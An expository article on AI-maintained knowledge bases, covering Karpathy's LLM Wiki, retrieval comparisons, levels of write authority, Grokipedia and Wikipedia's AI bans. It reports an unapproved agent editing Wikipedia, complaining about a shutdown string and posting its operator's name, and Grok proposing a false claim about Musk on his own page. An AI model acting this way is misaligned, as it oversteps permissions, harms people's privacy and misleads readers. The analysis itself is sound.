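# How much of a knowledge base an AI should write and maintain, and under what human control

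## What an AI does when it maintains a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a lasting, organised collection of written pages that a person or an organisation relies on, such as a researcher's linked notes, a company's internal wiki or a support team's handbook. Until recently, people wrote almost all such pages themselves. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take over much of the work. A model with tools for opening and changing files can summarise a new document, correct the pages that document affects and link them together. A model that does this job is a maintaining AI. People who use one disagree about how much of the writing to hand over and which changes a person should see before they are made.

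### Why pages go stale

A personal knowledge base holds what its owner expects to need again and would otherwise forget. *How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"* (Ferreira, Segura and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven computer scientists at a Brazilian laboratory who use Obsidian, a program for keeping linked notes. How the scientists expected to look something up later affected how they filed it, and the filing was ongoing. One put every new note in an inbox folder and sorted the folder about once a week. Another had spread notes over three separate collections and now found the indexes confusing.

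In an organisation, the pages also serve people who were not there when something was decided or built, and keeping them current gets harder with size. The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, has about 6,000 members and a wiki that grew from some 7,000 pages in 2010 to more than 35,000. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the wiki is out of date because people seldom revise or retire a page once its author has moved on. The assistant it describes for searching the wiki included only the 4,450 pages modified in the previous five years, roughly one in eight.

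Content ages at very different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that the median time before newer text replaced old text on Wikipedia was 46 days for an article's opening sentence, 93 days for section text and about ten years for the fields of the fact box. Editors also reword correct sentences, so these figures measure turnover more than error. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports, as a rule of thumb from practice, that knowledge goes stale first when it describes something outside the knowledge base that changes, and that it goes stale when that thing changes, regardless of the review schedule. An on-call list is wrong from the day the rota changes, and an annual review may catch it eleven months later. The owner's needs change too. On SAP's community blog, ladenaw identifies exploratory work, where nobody knows the best structure in advance, as the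 point when people start over or abandon the wiki.

### Sources, pages and a file of rules

The common design in 2026 for handing this upkeep to an AI comes from *LLM Wiki*, a short note that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in April (Karpathy, 2026). It has three layers. The bottom layer holds the sources, which are original documents from outside, such as articles, meeting transcripts and data files. The AI may read these but never change them. The layer above holds the pages, plain text files in which the AI summarises the sources, combines them or adds to what they say. The third layer is a rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema, that sets out the folder layout, the page format and the steps for each operation. Two further files help with finding things. The index has a one-line summary of every page, and the AI adds an entry to the log each time it does something.

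AAIF's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (2026) describes how the programme chair of several conferences uses this design. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, reads raw event material and keeps pages on speakers, sessions, topics and trends. Its rules include updating an existing page before creating a new one, letting stale trends lapse, and distinguishing one-off observations from patterns that recur across events. The last rule takes judgement, and the model can break any of the rules because a rules file is only text in its input. File permissions can enforce a ban on changing sources by blocking the change.

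The way an AI uses the files can also differ from what the designer expected. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) studied a real personal knowledge base of 709 pages that an AI maintains. Karpathy's note has the AI read the index first, but Cochran's agent, which was free to choose how to find pages, never loaded the index. It guessed the page's location from the question and opened the page directly.

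The design has spread beyond hobbyists. Nous Research ships instructions for it with its Hermes agent. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki*, from Nous Research, has the human choose the sources and direct the analysis, while the agent does the summarising, filing and upkeep. Google Cloud has turned the pattern into a shared file format, the Open Knowledge Format, according to The Decoder's *Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format turns scattered docs into Markdown files*.

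### Retrieval compared with written pages

An AI can answer questions from an organisation's documents without writing any pages of its own. The older method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), works this way, and the ATLAS assistant uses it. The software cuts each document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a physicist asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and also runs a keyword search. It then merges the two rankings by giving each passage the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. A passage ranked first in both lists scores 2/61, twice as much as one ranked first in one list and absent from the other. A language model then writes an answer from the highest-scoring passages and shows links to the original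 documents.

Retrieval leaves the wiki unchanged. According to *Beyond Memory* (2026), retrieval does not compile or cross-reference information, or keep it current between sessions. In Karpathy's design, the AI combines information when a document arrives, and starts from the result when answering later questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether this gives better answers. Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, tested an AI-written wiki and a retrieval system on 59 questions about a university course. They did about equally well on single facts. On the 14 questions that needed material from several pages, an AI judge gave the wiki 9.93 out of 10 and retrieval 8.14, but the whole wiki had only 12 pages. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, used 24 research papers and 13 questions, with predictions fixed in advance.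 The wiki was again better at connecting findings, but it used about 21 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per question. A retrieval system that first broke the question into parts closed most of the gap with fewer tokens than the wiki. Two human annotators found support for 78% of retrieval's cited claims and for 78% or 86% of the wiki's, a difference too small to establish an advantage. Cochran also cites a study by Zhang in which the wiki used fewer tokens than retrieval, and notes that Zhang's system gave the model preselected pages, while Cochran's let it browse.

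Better answers alone are therefore a weak reason to give an AI write access. The written design certainly adds a lasting text that people can read and correct, but that text can also mislead them a year later.

### One document from arrival to consistency check

Suppose a software company's knowledge base holds a supplier's notice that support for version 12 of a database ends on 30 June. In February, a second notice moves the date to 31 March. Someone puts the new notice in the source folder and asks the AI to process it.

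The AI reads the notice and writes a summary page. It copies some details, such as the new date, the version number and perhaps a quoted sentence. It interprets the rest, selecting what matters and restating it, so anyone who reads only the summary misses whatever the AI left out. ladenaw calls summarising a "lossy compression". The usual safeguard is to let readers check the original. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki of 5,825 knowledge pages with a parallel folder of digests and full original articles. The folder is there for provenance, the record of where a statement came from, who or what wrote it, and who approved it.

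Next the AI updates the pages that the notice affects. Karpathy reckons that one source may touch 10 to 15 pages; here they would include the database's own page, the migration plan, the index and the log. Some systems plan these updates together with the summary. *SearchWiki* (2026) does so to lose less information and to avoid creating the same topic twice. Even to replace one date with another, the AI must first judge that the second notice overrides the first and does not concern, say, another edition of the product.

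Designers also differ over what to do with an existing claim when a new source conflicts with it. *Beyond Memory* keeps stale claims in place, and contrasts this with a design that overwrites them. hmbseaotter, a commenter on Karpathy's note, has the AI grade the severity of every conflict between a new source and the existing pages. The AI flags mild conflicts and continues. If it finds a hard contradiction, it stops and adds no more sources until the commenter has resolved the contradiction by hand and written down the reason.

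In March, an engineer asks which services will be running on an unsupported database in April. The AI opens the pages on the database and on the company's services, infers the answer by combining them, and writes it up with citations. No source contains that answer. If the list of services is a year old, the answer may be wrong even though every citation is correct.

Write-back means saving an AI's answer as a page in the knowledge base so that later answers can draw on it. Retrieval alone and ordinary chat don't do this. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) calls it "search write-back" and treats it as essential if a knowledge base is to improve with use. The paper found no write-back in the open-source versions of Karpathy's design that it examined, although Karpathy's note proposes filing good answers as pages.

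Write-back of this kind is self-production, meaning that the AI writes new content from existing pages or its own earlier answers, with no new source. The summary of the notice also contains the AI's judgement, but a reader can check it against the notice. The saved page on services at risk is based only on other pages, so a reader who wants to check it has to trace each of those pages back to its sources.

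The AI also runs a periodic consistency check for contradictions, stale claims, broken links and missing references. The same commenter leaves the link checks to ordinary scripts and uses the model only for checks that take judgement, and only on recently changed pages and their neighbours. This keeps the cost down, but the commenter concedes that a contradiction between two old pages can survive until the next full sweep.

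A check can lead to different kinds of repair. Fixing a link adds no claim, while settling a conflict by going back to the two notices is interpretation. If the check shows that a dozen pages mention the migration and none describes it, the AI may write the missing page. This is self-production if the AI writes it from those dozen pages, even though it looks like routine maintenance, but not if it first fetches a new document from the web.

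### Six levels of write authority

Write authority is what the maintaining AI may change, and whether a person must agree first. From least to most, it runs as follows.

1. Read only. The AI answers questions and people do all the writing, as on the ATLAS wiki.
2. Suggest. The AI reports what it would change, and a person makes the change or leaves it. Another commenter under Karpathy's note, distorx, runs a check over about 7,500 notes that ends in a list of unlinked pages and possible duplicates; a check that stops there belongs at this level.
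3. Draft in a separate area. The AI writes whole pages, but readers do not see them yet. Karpathy keeps the pages in git, a system that records every version of a set of files, and with git the AI can work on a parallel copy until a person merges it.
4. Change after approval. An approval gate holds each proposed change until a person accepts it. *memorywire* (2026) applies this to the stored memories of AI agents: the reviewer sees a diff, a display of exactly what the change adds, removes or alters, and the system writes nothing without approval.
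5. Change with later review. Edits take effect at once and a person reads them afterwards. Karpathy prefers to work this way, adding sources one at a time and checking the updated pages as they appear in Obsidian.
6. Change with no routine review. A person looks only when something seems wrong. The conference wiki that AAIF describes comes close, since the agent merges, corrects and retires pages and the human does none of it.

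One knowledge base can sit on several levels at once, because each kind of change has its own level. The commenter who stops only for hard contradictions has in effect put those on level 4 and milder conflicts on level 5 or 6. The software company might let its AI fix links without review, have a person review new summaries on Fridays, and require approval for every write-back page. Describing a wiki as "AI-maintained" therefore doesn't show which changes a person sees.

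### Who writes, who approves, who can undo, who answers

The level determines who writes and who approves, but not who can undo a change or who is responsible for the page.

Writing and approving need separate records. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds trust & provenance to Open Knowledge Format*, reports that the July version of Google's format has new optional fields, meant for settings where some agents write large volumes of documentation and others read it. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Open Knowledge Format Adds Five Trust Signals* lists "generated" and "verified" as distinct fields, so a page can show how it was produced without showing that anyone checked it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log can preserve the outcome of an approval without the evidence the reviewer saw. With only such a log, nobody at the software company could tell a year later whether the person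 who accepted the March date had the supplier's notice open or only a two-line diff.

Git can restore any earlier version of a page, no matter who approved the later one, but this doesn't correct other pages that may have drawn on the later version in the meantime. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* warns that everything that depends on a piece of knowledge inherits its errors. If the AI misread the supplier's date, restoring the database page doesn't correct the saved page on services at risk, or whatever the engineers planned from it. The person who can undo the edit may not know that the second page exists.

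A page owner is the named person responsible for a page, even if an AI or another person wrote it and someone else approved the last change. Hundreds of people wrote the ATLAS wiki without AI, and many of its pages had no one to look after them once their writers left. An AI could update those pages, but they would still have no owner.

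## The case for letting the AI write almost everything

Some people want the AI to write nearly every page, while its user chooses the sources and asks the questions. They argue that people usually neglect pages they have to maintain without an AI. On the ATLAS wiki, for example, people seldom revise a page once its author has moved on. If such neglect is normal, an AI-written page with a few errors may still be an improvement.

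### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy's case, made in a few lines at the end of his note, rests on three premises. The first is that people abandon wikis because upkeep grows faster than the wiki's value. Each added page may need changing when new information arrives, and the person who has to change it often gains little from doing so.

His second premise is that this work is bookkeeping, such as updating cross-references, keeping summaries current, noting when new data contradicts old claims, and keeping dozens of pages consistent. He says this is the tedious part, not the reading and thinking.

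The third premise is that language models can do the bookkeeping with almost no effort. A model doesn't get bored or forget a cross-reference, and it can change 15 files in one pass, so Karpathy concludes that the wiki will stay maintained. He thinks the human should choose the sources, direct the analysis, ask good questions and think about what it all means, and the model should do everything else. For a company wiki, he adds only that people would "possibly" review the updates.

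Karpathy connects the idea to the memex, a private store of linked documents that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. Bush couldn't say who would maintain the links, and Karpathy thinks language models can do that work.

A commenter on Karpathy's note, distorx, calls near-zero maintenance the crux of the design and claims to have achieved it. Their wiki describes a group of about 30 computers and the services on them. Scheduled programs copy facts from the live systems into notes, and an agent helps keep the notes linked. One linking pass cut the share of notes that no other note links to from about 31% to 19%. This is a favourable case, because much of the content comes straight from machines and needs little interpretation. The linking pass also writes only to hub pages that list other notes, so it can't damage the notes themselves.

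### A reporter's wiki after a month

News stories need more interpretation than server settings. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work* (2026), Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, describes using an AI-written wiki to track the news. He had begun in 2024 by keeping pages himself on long-running stories, such as the possibility that AI would cause mass job losses, and adding links as he came across them. As the pages multiplied, he fell behind and then became reluctant to start new ones, which fits the first premise well.

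In the summer of 2026 Newton had Claude build a wiki on Karpathy's pattern. Claude started with the whole Platformer archive since 2020, extracted people, companies and concepts, and wrote a page on each. Every morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script reads them and works out where they belong. After just over a month the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The page on Meta had more than 12,000 words and over 1,300 links to other pages, and he admits it is of little practical use from day to day.

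The wiki helped most with a complicated story that kept changing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and new details emerged every few days for weeks. Before writing or going on a podcast, Newton opened the page on the breach to refresh his memory, which he says saved him a great deal of time. The wiki also gave him story ideas. He noticed a page on AI and Congress, found several recent stories there and pitched the subject as a podcast segment.

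Newton also reports "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long and need shortening, and bugs stop one process or another until someone fixes them. He found Claude's compressed style close to unreadable, so he had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the system to sound more like a news agency. He now maintains software and style instead of filing links. He thinks the trade is worth it and found the wiki the most useful thing he tried all year for the desk-bound part of his job, although he considers it too clunky to recommend with confidence.

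This is one enthusiast's account, and the wiki is too new for anyone to know how its pages will age. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

While Newton used the page on the breach, he also opened the original sources to make sure the model hadn't made up anything he was about to say. He could do this quickly because the AI's timelines link to the sources. The habit suits a reporter, who has to check facts before publishing anyway. Someone on a support desk who looks up a refund rule during a call is much less likely to open the contract behind it. Newton's checks also protect what he publishes more than the wiki, because he checks only the claims he is about to use.

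### How much of the upkeep is bookkeeping

Karpathy reads what his AI writes too. He notes that many sources can be added at once with less supervision, but he adds them one at a time and tells the AI what to emphasise as he reads. He doesn't say whether he does this to catch mistakes or to learn the material, but either way he makes the editorial decision about emphasis himself.

The tasks he lists as bookkeeping differ in how much judgement they need. Adding a link between two pages about the same database needs very little. To keep a summary current, the AI has to decide whether a new fact matters enough to include and what to cut to make room for it. To note a contradiction, it has to decide whether two statements are about the same thing, as with the database supplier's two notices.

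The commenter hmbseaotter has divided the work along these lines, using scripts to check links and the model to grade contradictions. Another script searches every page for unresolved hard contradictions and halts the AI if it finds one. That script is reliable, but it depends on the model's label, so it won't halt the AI if the model has marked a hard contradiction as soft.

Karpathy also has the AI do work that is not on his list. It extracts what is important from each source, and strengthens or challenges the overall synthesis. This is the reading and thinking that he said was not tedious. His premises therefore support handing over the upkeep, but he hands over the interpretation too. To justify that, he needs to assume either that the model interprets well enough that no one has to check what it writes, or that something other than a person will catch its mistakes. Another commenter,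 lidorshimoni, doubts the first assumption and asks how to stop repeated rewriting from removing nuance and turning errors into accepted truth.

### The Error Book

*Retrieval as Reasoning*, by a team at Tencent's WeChat, describes LLM-Wiki, a system designed to make the other assumption true. An AI turns documents into linked pages, and the system uses automatic checks where Karpathy relies on his own reading. Mistakes found by the checks go into a file called the Error Book, along with rules for avoiding them. The Error Book works in five steps.

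1. After each batch of documents, ordinary code looks for structural errors, such as links to pages that don't exist or changes to pages the AI had not selected for updating. A language model then checks whether claims have support in the source digest that the page cites, and compares a sample of related pages for contradictions.
2. The system traces each error to a cause. The AI may, for instance, have assumed that a page existed without looking at the index.
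3. It turns the cause into a written rule, in this case never to link to a page that the index doesn't list.
4. It adds every open rule to the AI's instructions for the next documents.
5. Every ten batches it rechecks the pages that had errors. If an error no longer appears, the system closes the entry.

New rules don't fix existing pages, so the system also repairs them, and no step requires a person. Code fixes broken links, formatting and index entries after every batch. Less often, a model deals with unsupported facts, contradictions, missing pages and incomplete digests. A repair can introduce a new error, so the build ends with three rounds that alternate between code and model repairs.

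The errors these checks found give some support to the view that upkeep is mostly bookkeeping. Across four document collections, broken links made up 29% to 64% of the detected errors, and badly formed source references another 19% to 29%. Unsupported facts and contradictions together made up 8% to 10% in the three collections built from Wikipedia passages. They made up 20% in the fourth, a collection of writings by five modern Chinese prose writers, perhaps because such prose leaves more to interpretation. A false statement does more harm than a broken link, though, and the true share of unsupported facts and contradictions is probably higher in all four collections. Code can find every broken link, but the search for contradictions covers only a sample of pages, and a model that misread a passage while writing may misread it again while checking.

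### What the tests measured

*Retrieval as Reasoning* compared LLM-Wiki with seven other methods on three sets of 500 questions. Most of the questions require facts from more than one passage. One example is when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. LLM-Wiki's agent opened the page on John V, followed a link labeled "father of John V" to the page on Ernest I, and found the date, 12 June 1516. Ordinary retrieval has trouble with this question because the passage with the date may not mention John V.

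The main measure, F1, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Compared with a three-word reference that contains both its words, the answer "June 1516" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it would score 0.8. The table shows results for the strongest competitor, LightRAG, which retrieves from a graph of entities and relations, and for three simpler versions.

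| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 0.551 | 0.456 | 0.638 |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 0.764 | 0.611 | 0.815 |
| LightRAG | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.847 |
| LLM-Wiki without the Error Book | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| LLM-Wiki | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.911 |

The Error Book added between 3.4 and 4.0 points (hundredths of F1). On HotpotQA, that was enough to move the system from behind LightRAG to ahead of it. Letting the agent follow links and search again mattered more, since scores fell by 11.7 to 13.8 points when the team removed that ability and left the wiki unchanged.

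So automatic checking makes an AI-written wiki more useful for answering questions, which supports the view. It doesn't show that the pages are accurate enough to go unread, because the tests scored answers, and a page can contain false statements that no question touches. The team used human judges only to check the AI that marked the answers to a further set of questions, about the Chinese writings. Three of the paper's authors scored 240 of those answers and agreed with the AI on 89.6% of them. The paper has no human count of false statements on the pages with and without the Error Book.

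On that further set, LLM-Wiki came first overall, with 70.4% against 68.3% for the next best method, HippoRAG 2. But it lost, 76.0% to 78.3%, on questions that a single document could answer. *Retrieval as Reasoning* attributes the loss to pages sometimes omitting fine detail when they condense a source. None of the Error Book's seven error types covers a true detail missing from a page that has all its required sections, though a person who had read the source might notice the omission.

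The documents also stayed fixed throughout the tests. The AI built the wiki in batches, but it never had to handle facts that went out of date, which the paper lists as future work. The paper therefore tests how well an AI builds a knowledge base, while Karpathy's argument is mainly about how well an AI maintains one.

### Grokipedia

The largest public trial of upkeep by AI is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk's company xAI in October 2025. It started with about 885,000 articles and now has over six million. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on changes to them, while readers can only suggest edits. By early 2026, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. On 31 January, one day after the release of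 a batch of Epstein files that mentioned Musk several times, Grok proposed adding to his entry that the files had never mentioned him.

Grokipedia is an imperfect guide to private wikis because its owner has strong views about what an encyclopedia should say and its readers don't choose the sources. Much of its text also follows Wikipedia closely. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that, among nearly 18,000 pairs of articles, many matched closely and a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. So only the passages that Grok changed show how well it writes. PolitiFact reviewed such passages and found new material that was unreferenced, unsupported by the cited sources, misleading or opinionated. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources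 as Wikipedia but that a smaller share of them are reliable. That study relied partly on ratings by Wikipedia's editors, which favours Wikipedia. Both reviews date from the weeks after the launch, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found the next version much less wordy.

In an August 2026 audit of Grokipedia's upkeep, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) began with a few suggestions that had waited more than six weeks for a decision. The typical wait after the launch had been about three minutes. To find out whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding the uncontroversial fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Grokipedia's page on SpaceX didn't mention the sale, and other readers' suggestions to add it were still waiting.

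They then collected 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit, 225,496 suggestions in all. Decisions fell to essentially zero after 25 April, and 13,002 suggestions had no decision. To check whether Grok was still editing pages while the queue was frozen, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the body text. Spam overload doesn't explain the halt, because 97% of the suggestions were labelled as factual updates, and Grokipedia had been accepting about three-quarters of those.

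The edit log was also unreliable. A mass rewrite in March seems to have broken the link between old suggestions and the passages they referred to. The log then showed many accepted edits as rejected, which would have misled anyone using it to find out how a sentence got into an article. On the page for the actress Prunella Scales, the log now listed nine of ten edits that Grok had approved in launch week as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article.

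Karpathy's third premise is that the model doesn't get bored. Grokipedia's upkeep still stopped for more than three months without an announcement, and readers and outside researchers were the ones who noticed. Thirteen of those readers had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions. Newton looks at his wiki every morning, so he is likely to notice when a script stops running, but a company handbook that most people open twice a year could go without updates for much longer.

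Grokipedia has since started processing edits again. The Turkish news site Mynet reports in *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* that Grok is rechecking the references in many articles and that it accepted a test suggestion from The Verge to add a video game's release date. Grok had checked the article on Barack Obama two days earlier, but its last check of the article on Honolulu was about seven months old.

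## The case for keeping the writing with people

In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors took the opposite course from Grokipedia and barred language models from writing or rewriting articles in the English edition, with two exceptions. People who share their view accept AI as an assistant that searches, points out mistakes and suggests corrections, but they want a person to write whatever readers will rely on. Their case rests partly on how often models make errors, but they also argue that AI text shifts work onto whoever has to check it, that readers need reasons to trust a page, and that people come to understand a subject by writing about it.

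### What English Wikipedia forbids

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model "to generate or rewrite article content". The ban covers new paragraphs as well as whole articles, and it makes no general exception for text that a person has read and approved, so human approval alone would not make AI-written text acceptable.

The copyediting exception lets editors ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can go beyond the request and change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. The exception first covered "refinements", which could be read broadly. A week after the rule passed, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". Limiting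 the exception to editors' own writing makes sense because the person who wrote a sentence is well placed to notice when its meaning has changed.

The other exception lets a model translate an entire article from another language's Wikipedia. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources. These conditions address the kinds of errors 404 Media found in AI translations, which included swapped sources, unsourced sentences and paragraphs based on unrelated material. An editor who reads both languages can compare a translation with the original sentence by sentence, which is much easier than checking an article that a model has written from ten separate sources.

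The rule replaced a narrower guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, which said only that models should not generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). Under that guideline, an editor could still add AI-written sections to an existing article. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, told 404 Media that an earlier attempt to expand the guideline had failed, although the discussion showed support for something similar. Lebleu then wrote the new version with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and remove AI-generated errors.

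Editors overwhelmingly accepted it on 20 March, though sources differ on the exact vote. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports 40 to 2, while some other reports give 44 to 2. Wikipedia's own guideline gives no count, and neither does *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's newspaper. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) puts the number of participants at more than 40.

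### Why the editors wanted a ban

The guideline's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which require articles to be neutral, rest on reliable published sources and contain no original research. Wikipedia's essay on large language models warns that a model may invent facts and references, libel living people or produce text that conflicts with the site's copyright policy.

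A reviewer can catch an invented reference fairly easily by looking for the source and failing to find it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report from Wiki Education, which trains new contributors, describes spot checks of this kind. A real source that doesn't support the sentence it follows is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to get hold of the source and read it. In January 2026 Wiki Education warned against pasting AI output into articles because the text often couldn't be verified against the sources it cited.

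This is why workload matters so much to editors. The essay describes an informal social contract in which contributors take enough care with their edits that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone using a model can produce in a minute what a volunteer may need an hour to check. Lebleu told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that editors were being overwhelmed. In August 2025, administrators gained the power to delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, but that power doesn't cover a few AI-written paragraphs in the middle of a good article.

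Errors on Wikipedia also spread. Alex Lum, an editor for more than 20 years, told Information Age that search engines, voice assistants and AI models all draw on its text. A false statement that one model writes into an article can reappear in another model's answer, which he calls a feedback loop.

Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians that humans write their content. This is a view about what kind of encyclopedia Wikipedia should be, so it would still apply if a model made no mistakes.

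The editors accept some kinds of automation. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, and one of the first turned census data into short articles on American towns. A bot like that fills a template from a table, so someone who has examined the program and the data has a good idea of what it will write. Examining a language model doesn't make its sentences predictable enough for anyone to approve them in advance.

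### The German rule

German Wikipedia had already adopted a ban, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports 208 votes in favour and 108 against, or 65.8% in favour. Several opponents argued that such a large change should need a two-thirds majority, which the proposal would have missed by three votes. Opposition was much greater than in the English discussion, where far fewer people took part.

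The German rule covers text that a model has created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. Editors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar but may not copy its other suggestions for wording. They may also use it to translate articles if they fully check the translation, and to do research if they evaluate the findings themselves. The rule bans AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each change, which excludes the two highest levels of write authority.

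Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but only when the evidence is very clear. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, is less strict. Its AI strategy for 2025–2028 treats AI as a tool for research, quality control, error detection and fighting vandalism.

### An agent that edited on its own

A case from early March shows how an unsupervised agent can burden volunteers even when its articles are passable. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) calls the agent Tom-Assistant, though its Wikipedia account was named TomWikiAssist. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. It wrote about Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, and about two AI safety topics, constitutional AI and scalable oversight.

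The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, reports that volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. When they raised this, the agent replied that it was built on Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. An editor then blocked the account.

The agent had broken the rule that bots need approval before they edit. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the block was for running unapproved bot scripts, and ForkLog names Lebleu as the editor who imposed it. In a 12 March blog post, the agent acknowledged that it had not applied for approval. Its new articles also went against the November guideline. The block was not based on the stricter rule of 20 March, which editors had not yet adopted.

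The main problem was the agent's behavior rather than the quality of its articles. The Wikipedian calls the article on Long Bets a competent summary and thinks the agent generated far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. The agent complained there about an editor who had used a string of characters meant to shut down Claude-based agents. It also posted what it claimed was its operator's full name, though Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' identities. Volunteers had to deal with all of this.

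The agent's user page included a promise to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its contributions. But a program can't answer for an error the way a person can, and the editors couldn't be sure who was running it. A second suspected agent, reported on 19 March, hid its origin by using residential internet addresses and ignored warnings. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model.

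### What readers need from a wiki

Most knowledge bases don't get large numbers of contributions from strangers. Andreas Gohr of CosmoCode, the company that develops the wiki software DokuWiki, raises an objection that applies to them too. His *Thoughts on "LLM Wikis"* responds to Karpathy's design and to colleagues who hoped that nobody would have to write anything down any more. He argues that collecting information is not the same as creating knowledge. Someone who feeds ten years of project emails to an AI, he says, will get summaries of conversations but not the organisation's know-how.

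His argument doesn't fully support his claim that a model alone can't turn information into knowledge. LLM-Wiki, the Tencent system, did well on questions that required facts from several passages, so AI-written pages can do more than repeat one document at a time. But much of what an experienced colleague knows was never in a document. Emails may show that a team changed suppliers but not why, because two people settled it over the phone. A person writing the page can ask them, but an AI that has only the emails will leave the reason out or guess.

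Gohr also argues that people must be able to find their way around a wiki. Karpathy's design puts hundreds of files in one folder with a single index, and Gohr says this makes it hard for readers to see what is missing, what is redundant or where to start. In a traditional wiki, people choose titles, links and introductory summaries to guide other people. Newton's overlong page on Meta is some evidence for Gohr's argument. Cochran found that an AI may not use the index at all, so it can keep working well while the parts that people use to navigate deteriorate.

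A shared wiki is harder to trust because readers may not know who wrote a page or why it changed. Gohr asks who gets the credit or blame for an edit when agents can rewrite whole sections at any time. Karpathy's pattern is for personal use, and Gohr finds nothing in it about ownership, permissions or approvals. A support worker who is unsure whether the refund rules cover a damaged parcel can ask the colleague who wrote them, but an AI that wrote them can only produce another interpretation of the same text.

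Gohr thinks agents can help a great deal, and CosmoCode offers an agent plugin for DokuWiki. He compares Karpathy's close supervision of the model to having an experienced engineer review all the code an AI writes, which he says is not necessarily faster or easier than traditional development. If he is right, people will need the same supervision to get Karpathy's results, and so will save less time than they expect.

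### Writing as a way of understanding

Note-takers have an older objection, which concerns the writer more than the reader. Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist, kept about 90,000 handwritten cards, cross-referenced by number. In his 1981 essay about them, *Kommunikation mit Zettelkästen*, he claimed that without writing, it is impossible to think in a demanding way that connects with other ideas. On this view, writing a note is part of working out the thought.

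In *How to Take Smart Notes* (2017), Sönke Ahrens builds a method on Luhmann's practice, telling readers to restate ideas in their own words and then write lasting notes in full sentences, as if for someone else. A reader who only underlines a passage may later recognise it and mistake that for understanding, whereas trying to explain it without copying soon reveals what they haven't understood. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes, argues that better thinking matters more than better note-taking. He organises his notes by concept instead of by book, so that with each new source he has to return to his earlier notes and decide how the new idea fits.

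Luhmann, Ahrens and Matuschak hold that a person does much of the thinking while linking notes and comparing new material with old, which challenges Karpathy's premise that upkeep is bookkeeping. For example, to decide whether a new article contradicts an old note, a person has to work out what each one claims. Someone who reads a finished list of contradictions may learn the answer without doing that work.

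The argument is persuasive as an account of how these writers work, but it doesn't establish how much other people lose when an AI writes for them. Answering that takes experiments on learning and memory. The argument is also stronger for some pages than for others. A student who has an AI write all her notes on a subject may do no other writing about it. Newton still writes his columns, so even with the wiki he does plenty of writing that helps him think. When one employee writes the travel-expenses page for 500 colleagues, the benefit to the writer is a minor consideration.

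### Replies to the case

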